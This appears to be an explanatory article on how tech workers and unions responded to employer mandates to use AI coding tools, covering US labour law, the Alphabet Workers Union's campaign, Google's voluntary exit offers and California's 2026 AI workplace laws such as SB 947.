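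Workers' worry about AI, whatever its cause, does not show how likely they are to lose their jobs. They can be right about the threat before it appears in layoff data, or they can mistake a tool that will change their job for one that will end it. American workers do not generally overestimate their risk of losing a job. In 2024, they put their chance of losing one for any reason within a year at 13%, below the actual rate of 16%.

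### Could anyone prove that a mandate caused a layoff?

A rise in the general risk of layoffs doesn't show who lost a job because of it. In a hypothetical area with 10,000 engineers, 300 lose their jobs in a normal year and 500 do after AI arrives. Even if AI caused the entire increase, 300 of the 500 would have lost their jobs anyway, and the total doesn't show which ones. If the extra 200 layoffs came from spending on data centres, a mandate may have caused none of them.

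Mandates and layoffs may also appear together because they have the same cause. Hartley and colleagues point out that companies in difficulty may push workers to adopt AI "in order to produce more with less". If a company whose sales had fallen introduced a mandate in March and laid people off in June, employees would naturally see the mandate as preparation for the layoffs, even though the company might have made the same cuts without it.

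Better evidence would come from inside the company. If light AI users made up 30% of a department but 60% of those it dismissed, that would suggest that AI use had influenced the choice. But the light users might have worked on a product the company was closing, so the comparison would have to be between people on the same team with similar results. An instruction to managers to consider AI use when choosing whom to dismiss would be stronger evidence. Showing that a mandate had increased the number of layoffs would require different evidence, such as a staffing plan that cut jobs because AI had saved time.

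A laid-off employee usually knows only their own rating and perhaps their own token count. The employer has everyone else's, along with the list of who was laid off and the reasons for choosing them.

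## What could workers do about it, and what did they win?

American workers can legally protest together against an AI mandate, but very few can make their employer negotiate over one. Employers only have to negotiate with a union that represents a majority of the workers concerned, and the engineers at Google's and Meta's American offices have no such union. By the end of November 2026, Meta had added a pause button to its tracking software, Google had offered thousands of people money to leave, and California had limited automated firing, but none of these changes gave engineers the right to turn down an AI tool.

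### What an employer can require

Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time, for any reason the law doesn't prohibit or for no reason. No general rule protects people who refuse to use a coding assistant, so an employer can usually require the tool and dismiss whoever refuses. Brian Armstrong said Coinbase dismissed some engineers merely for missing a deadline to set the tools up.

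Contracts and anti-discrimination law limit employers' power to require AI use. An engineer whose contract allows dismissal only for certain reasons could argue that avoiding a chatbot isn't one of them. A blind engineer whose screen reader doesn't work with the required tool could ask for another way to do the job. The 26 employees suing Meta rely on similar protections for people on leave, and they could win even if Meta had the right to reward AI use.

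Other countries give employees more protection. The Next Web noted that courts in China have recently ruled that employers can't lawfully dismiss someone to replace them with AI. That rule wouldn't help much against a mandate to use AI, because an engineer who refused would be dismissed for refusing the tool rather than because AI had replaced them.

### Protest and refusal

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions in private companies, protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union. According to Bloomberg Government's *Why Google Workers Are Looking for That ‘Union’ Label*, the protection applies whenever two or more workers act jointly, whatever they call themselves. An engineer who tells her manager that an AI assistant wastes her time has no protection if she is speaking only for herself. But if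 she and two colleagues write to the manager about how AI use affects their ratings, their employer can't lawfully punish them for the letter.

The three would have a much weaker legal case if they kept working but refused to open the assistant, because labour law doesn't usually protect people who stay on the job and choose which instructions to follow. They could strike, since Section 7 also covers strikes by people without a union. But their employer could then hire permanent replacements, an enormous risk for an engineer on an H-1B visa.

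Bloomberg Government adds that workers can protest without losing their jobs "at least on paper". If an employer fires an organiser anyway, the organiser has to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the Act, and may be out of work for a long time before it decides. Supervisors have no Section 7 rights, which means many of the managers who have to pass on the pressure to use AI can't safely join the protests.

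Section 7 also generally protects colleagues who compare their pay, ratings and working conditions. If forty engineers from the same department pooled their records, they might get a rough idea of whether low AI use had made dismissal more likely.

### What Google owes the Alphabet Workers Union

A union normally wins the right to bargain when a majority in a defined group of workers, called a bargaining unit, votes for it, or when the employer recognises it voluntarily. When the AWU was founded, the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources at large companies, pointed out that the AWU was not taking this route. The AWU wanted to influence particular company decisions instead.

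The AWU is therefore not the recognized bargaining agent for Google's own engineers. Its roughly 1,400 members make up less than 1% of Alphabet's workforce, and it would be far short of a majority even if everyone who signed the July petition joined. Bloomberg Government points out that the NLRB has never held that an employer must bargain with a group that lacks a majority, so the Board would have to change its position before the AWU could force Google to negotiate. Until then, Google has no duty to bargain with the AWU over AI mandates, ratings, severance or layoffs, though it is free to talk to the union.

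The union could require Google to negotiate without winning the support of half of Alphabet's workers, because a bargaining unit can be much smaller. In a hypothetical unit of 200 engineers on one product, 60 signatures would be enough to ask the NLRB for an election, and a majority of the votes cast would win it. Google would then have to negotiate with those 200 engineers, but could leave its policies unchanged for everyone else.

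If Google had recognized a union, it would probably have had to notify the union and negotiate before it started letting managers consider AI use in reviews, because reviews affect pay. A union has a weaker claim to bargain over the decision to adopt a coding tool, but it can usually demand talks about the effects, such as extra reviewing, training or job losses. The employer has to negotiate in good faith but doesn't have to agree. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, it can generally impose its last offer.

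The AWU has come closer to bargaining with Google on behalf of contractors. In American labour law, a "joint employer" controls another company's workers closely enough to be liable for how they are treated. It must also negotiate with them if they unionise, according to The Star's *Google illegally cut contract staffers who worked on AI, US union alleges* (2023). In 2023, the union asked the NLRB to recognise Google as a joint employer of 118 writers, designers and launch coordinators at the consultancy Accenture. Their work included improving the answers of Google's AI chatbot. In July, more than 70% of them learned that they would lose their jobs, according to Fortune's *Union accuses Google of retaliating against workers for organizing* (2023), and the union alleged illegal retaliation.

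In another case, the NLRB ruled that Google was a joint employer of YouTube workers in Texas supplied by the staffing company Cognizant. Google told SHRM that it did not object to their unionizing but would appeal because it did not control their terms of employment. Even a final victory for these contractors would not require Google to bargain with its own engineers.

### Unions that have a contract

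In May 2026, 2,100 IT employees at the University of California voted to join University Professional and Technical Employees (UPTE). Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026) calls this the largest effort to organise technology workers in American history. Members gave the layoff protections in UPTE's last contract with the university as one reason for joining.

Max Belasco, who runs teaching technology at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles, had a union job until the university moved his work to a non-union title and offered it to him as a promotion. He accepted, and told Jacobin that he had regretted it ever since. He lost many of the union contract's protections and paid more for health insurance, and colleagues who had stayed in the union caught up with his pay within a year. Employers can shrink a bargaining unit this way without dismissing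 anyone. AI could give them more opportunities to do so, because they rewrite job descriptions when they introduce it, as Google did for some engineers in 2025.

Many union contracts replace at-will employment with a rule that the employer needs "just cause" to dismiss someone. A manager who fired an engineer for ignoring an AI assistant would then have to show that the instruction to use it was reasonable, that the engineer knew the possible consequences and that dismissal was a fair penalty. The engineer could still lose, since an arbitrator might well consider it reasonable to require a standard tool, but the manager would have to justify the dismissal, which Armstrong did not have to do.

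A contract that protects workers against layoffs, with notice, severance or first claim on another vacancy, can still leave the employer free to demand daily AI use. To restrict that demand, a union would need a clause on how people do their work. The clause could let employees finish a task without AI if the result meets the same standard, or bar managers from using token counts in performance ratings.

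Unions with contracts also have to weigh AI against other priorities. The New York Times Tech Guild, one of the largest tech unions in the country, has more than 700 members, Bansal reported. On May 20, 2026, members of the newspaper's separate New York Times Guild rallied for stronger AI protections, affordable health care, guaranteed hybrid work and higher pay, according to a photo caption in Smith (2026), *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*. A union that asks for all of these may have to give up some of its AI demands to get higher pay.

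In San José, several public unions spent much of 2026 in slow contract talks with the city. San José Spotlight (2026) reported in September that a key sticking point was their demand that the city guarantee it would not use new AI tools to shrink its workforce. The unions had not won that guarantee, but the city had to discuss it, whereas Google did not have to respond to the July petition. Like UPTE's layoff protections, the San José demand is about keeping jobs, so city employees could win it and still have to use AI every day.

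### Did the campaign win the exit offers at Google?

The AWU's most impressive claim is that Google has offered voluntary exits to more than 70,000 people since the job-security campaign began in January 2025. That is more than a third of Alphabet's workforce. On June 10, 2025, Google announced offers in several large divisions, including research, marketing and finance. The union counted over 60,000 people by September, and offers at YouTube brought its total to nearly 70,000 in October. In February 2026, Google made the offer to its Global Business & Operations division for the first time and to Platforms & Devices for a second time.

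The union had asked for this kind of offer and has claimed credit for it. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) said in a statement that the February round showed that "organizing works". Its best evidence is its own account of a remark by Sundar Pichai, that leadership had responded because thousands of employees spoke up. But this is the union's paraphrase, and a chief executive announcing an unsettling programme has good reason to tell staff that they asked for it.

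Another Google executive's reasons for offering buyouts only partly support the union. TechYes' *Google buyouts search org* reports that the head of Knowledge & Information, the division that includes Search, wrote in a memo to staff of positive feedback on earlier pilots in other divisions and "requests within our org". Some of those requests may well have come from people who had signed the petition. But the executive also wanted everyone in the division to be "all-in" on building its future products, and a buyout conveniently gives employees who aren't a reason to leave.

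Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement on Google's Voluntary Exit Packages and RTO Mandates* (2025) notes that on the same day as the June offers, Google also told many fully remote employees living within 50 miles of an office to start coming in. If Google expected some staff to hate the new rule, it had a separate reason to pay them to leave.

Google might have offered some exits even without the workers' campaign. The Alphabet Workers Union wrote after the February round that no other large tech company had adopted such a programme. But that spring Microsoft, which had faced no comparable campaign, made its own buyout offer. The campaign at Google probably made the offers broader or more frequent by showing that thousands of people wanted them, though nobody outside Google's leadership can say by how much.

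The 70,000 figure is also higher than the number of jobs the offers saved, because most people who received one were never going to be laid off. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) itself said the YouTube offers had replaced "hundreds of layoffs". Sparing hundreds of people a layoff would still be an achievement. But the offers did not end compulsory cuts, and Google laid off staff in its cloud business in the spring of 2026.

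Google can also stop offering voluntary exits whenever it likes, which is why the July petition called for them to become an established policy, as KQED (2026) reported. The offers don't help an engineer who wants to stay at Google and use AI less. They may even weaken later protests against the mandate if the people who dislike it most take the money and leave.

### How Google and Oracle answered their workers

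The union tried to deliver the petition to Pichai in early 2025 and received no substantive response, according to Quartz (2026). In July 2026 it got to speak with a member of his staff, but Google has not publicly granted any of the four requests since then. Google's most specific public answer was to deny that it forces ratings into a distribution, as TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) reported. If that is true, Google would lose nothing by promising in writing not to use quotas.

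Former Oracle employees got even less. After the company's layoffs, workers from several countries formed a Slack group with help from Kaitlin Cort, who founded What We Will, an organisation for tech workers affected by AI. The group grew to hundreds of members. In April 2026, more than 600 people signed its letter asking for longer health coverage and higher severance, saying that Oracle's severance was below the industry standard. Oracle said it would accept only individual letters. Bansal reported that they sent those too, "but nothing happened".

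One organiser described sending requests through a ticketing portal and getting unexplained replies from anonymous human resources staff. "You don't know who you're talking to that can actually make a decision," the organiser told Bansal. By insisting on individual letters, Oracle could treat a dispute about its severance policy as 600 separate personal requests. It had no recognised union to answer to. The signatories had already lost their jobs, so they could not threaten to stop work.

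Timing probably helps explain why Meta's employees did better. They objected to the tracking programme while Meta still needed their work and data, and they won the pause button within weeks. The AWU has tried to settle severance terms before people need them, which is sensible because employees have much more influence before a layoff than after one.

### What California changed

In 2026, California went further than any other state in regulating AI at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that labour leaders had pushed for, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The leaders had told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. The best known of the seven bills is Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), which supporters call the "No Robo Bosses Act". Newsom signed it on September 30, and it takes effect on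 July 1, 2027.

SB 947 covers automated systems that produce scores, classifications or recommendations to assist or replace human decision-making. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result with other information. The employer must also notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe which of the employee's data the system used.

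Suppose that in August 2027 an employer's software combines token counts, code changes and ratings into one score, and recommends which 100 of 1,000 people to dismiss. The employer could not accept the list without having someone check it, and anyone dismissed mainly because of the score could find out what data had counted against them. This would leave them better off than employees laid off today.

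But the person doing the check may use managers' evaluations to confirm the score. If a manager has already marked an engineer down for rarely using AI, the reviewer can use that evaluation to confirm a low score based on the same complaint. A manager who personally decides that someone uses AI too little doesn't need the check. A plain table of token counts probably falls outside the law too, because the law's definition excludes databases and other compilations of data.

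The law sets a modest civil penalty of $500 per violation, so an employer that failed to notify 100 people might owe $50,000 if each counted as one violation. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, which would worry an employer more. The firm also notes that separate state rules against discrimination by automated systems have applied since October 2025. Those rules may be more useful to a worker penalised by such a system for taking parental leave.

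Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. That bill also covered hiring and promotion, HR Dive reported, and he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. The narrower scope got SB 947 through, but it also limits the law's effect on AI mandates. The law restricts only discipline and dismissal, while employers mostly reward AI use through ratings, bonuses and promotions. Its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, never presented it as a limit on AI use by employees. He wanted to stop companies from relying "entirely on robo bosses" to fire or discipline people, his office said.

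Some employers thought even this went too far. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) objected that the bill regulated low-risk systems and created compliance burdens and legal risk. A small farm that uses scheduling software has some reason to complain, since the bill applies to employers of every size and Google and Meta would find it much easier to comply.

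The table compares SB 947 with the other measures most relevant to tech workers, using the California Federation of Labor Unions' (2026) descriptions of the bills it sponsored.

| Measure | What it does | What employers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Requires human review of discipline and dismissals based mainly on automated systems | Let managers penalise low AI use themselves |
| SB 951 | Gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI | Carry out the layoffs |
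| AB 1883 | Bans AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data | Count tokens and active days |
| AB 1331 | Bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Monitor people at their desks |
| Executive order of May 2026 | Orders state agencies to study job losses and review severance and layoff notices | Continue as before |

An employer could obey all of these measures and still require every engineer to use an AI assistant daily, rate them on their use of it, and dismiss those who refuse.

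Newsom issued the executive order on May 21, the day after Meta's layoffs. *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) lists a public dashboard on AI's effects across industries, a review of severance policies and, within 180 days, recommendations for updating the state's layoff notice law. The order also told agencies to identify ways collective bargaining had helped workers. It places no immediate new duties on private employers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Executive Order N-6-26*.

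The 180 days ran until mid-November. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Aims to Soften AI’s Impact on Workers* (2026) suggested that employers could use the review to argue for delaying SB 951, the bill on AI layoff information. Legislators passed the bill anyway, and Newsom signed it in September. The law will help people find out how many layoffs AI causes, if employers report the reasons honestly.

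A bill that Newsom vetoed dealt more directly with the adoption of AI. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that it would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI programs that affected their members. A union could have used that time to ask who would have to use the program and whether managers would track its use. The bill would not have helped Google's engineers, because it covered only public employers. Tech workers at the University of California can't count on SB 947 either, because it applies to the university only if the regents who govern it agree.

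### Organising after July

Workers kept organising through the autumn, though mostly about other uses of AI. On September 1, South Bay unions and community groups launched the People's Tech Coalition outside San José City Hall. They demanded more control over workers' personal data, limits on AI tools at work and a say in decisions about new technology. The last demand could cover a requirement to use AI, but the speakers raised other problems. A security guard described an app and in-car cameras that tracked guards throughout their shifts, and a Safeway worker was worried about self-checkout machines.

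Two weeks later, protesters outside Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference in San Francisco objected to AI taking over jobs and to the company's work with immigration enforcement agencies, Johnson reported. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes the same two concerns as new reasons for Silicon Valley's employees to unionise. Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager who helps to run the Tech Workers Coalition, became active over the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza. The movement can attract people with very different grievances, but it then has to divide its attention between AI mandates, military contracts and immigration.

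In Britain, Google DeepMind employees voted in May to unionise to try to stop the company from supplying AI for military use. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in November to let the union Prospect recruit at its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Prospect's organisers can now try to persuade employees to join inside the building, while AWU members in Mountain View have to rely mostly on each other.

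Emily Mazo, the Columbia researcher, told Bansal that lawmakers could require companies to give elected worker representatives seats on their boards, or create other bodies that let workers share in decisions. These representatives could question an AI mandate before it took effect, when management might still be willing to change it. But they would probably be a minority on the board, and some might favour the tools.

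Many of Google's own engineers had no choice about AI at work, and the AWU's next public dispute with the company was also about compulsory AI, this time in schools. In November, the union criticised Google for bundling its AI tools with Search (Washenko, 2026, *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools*). More than 500 employees backed a petition asking the company to let schools switch off the AI features without losing Search (Young, 2026, *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule*).
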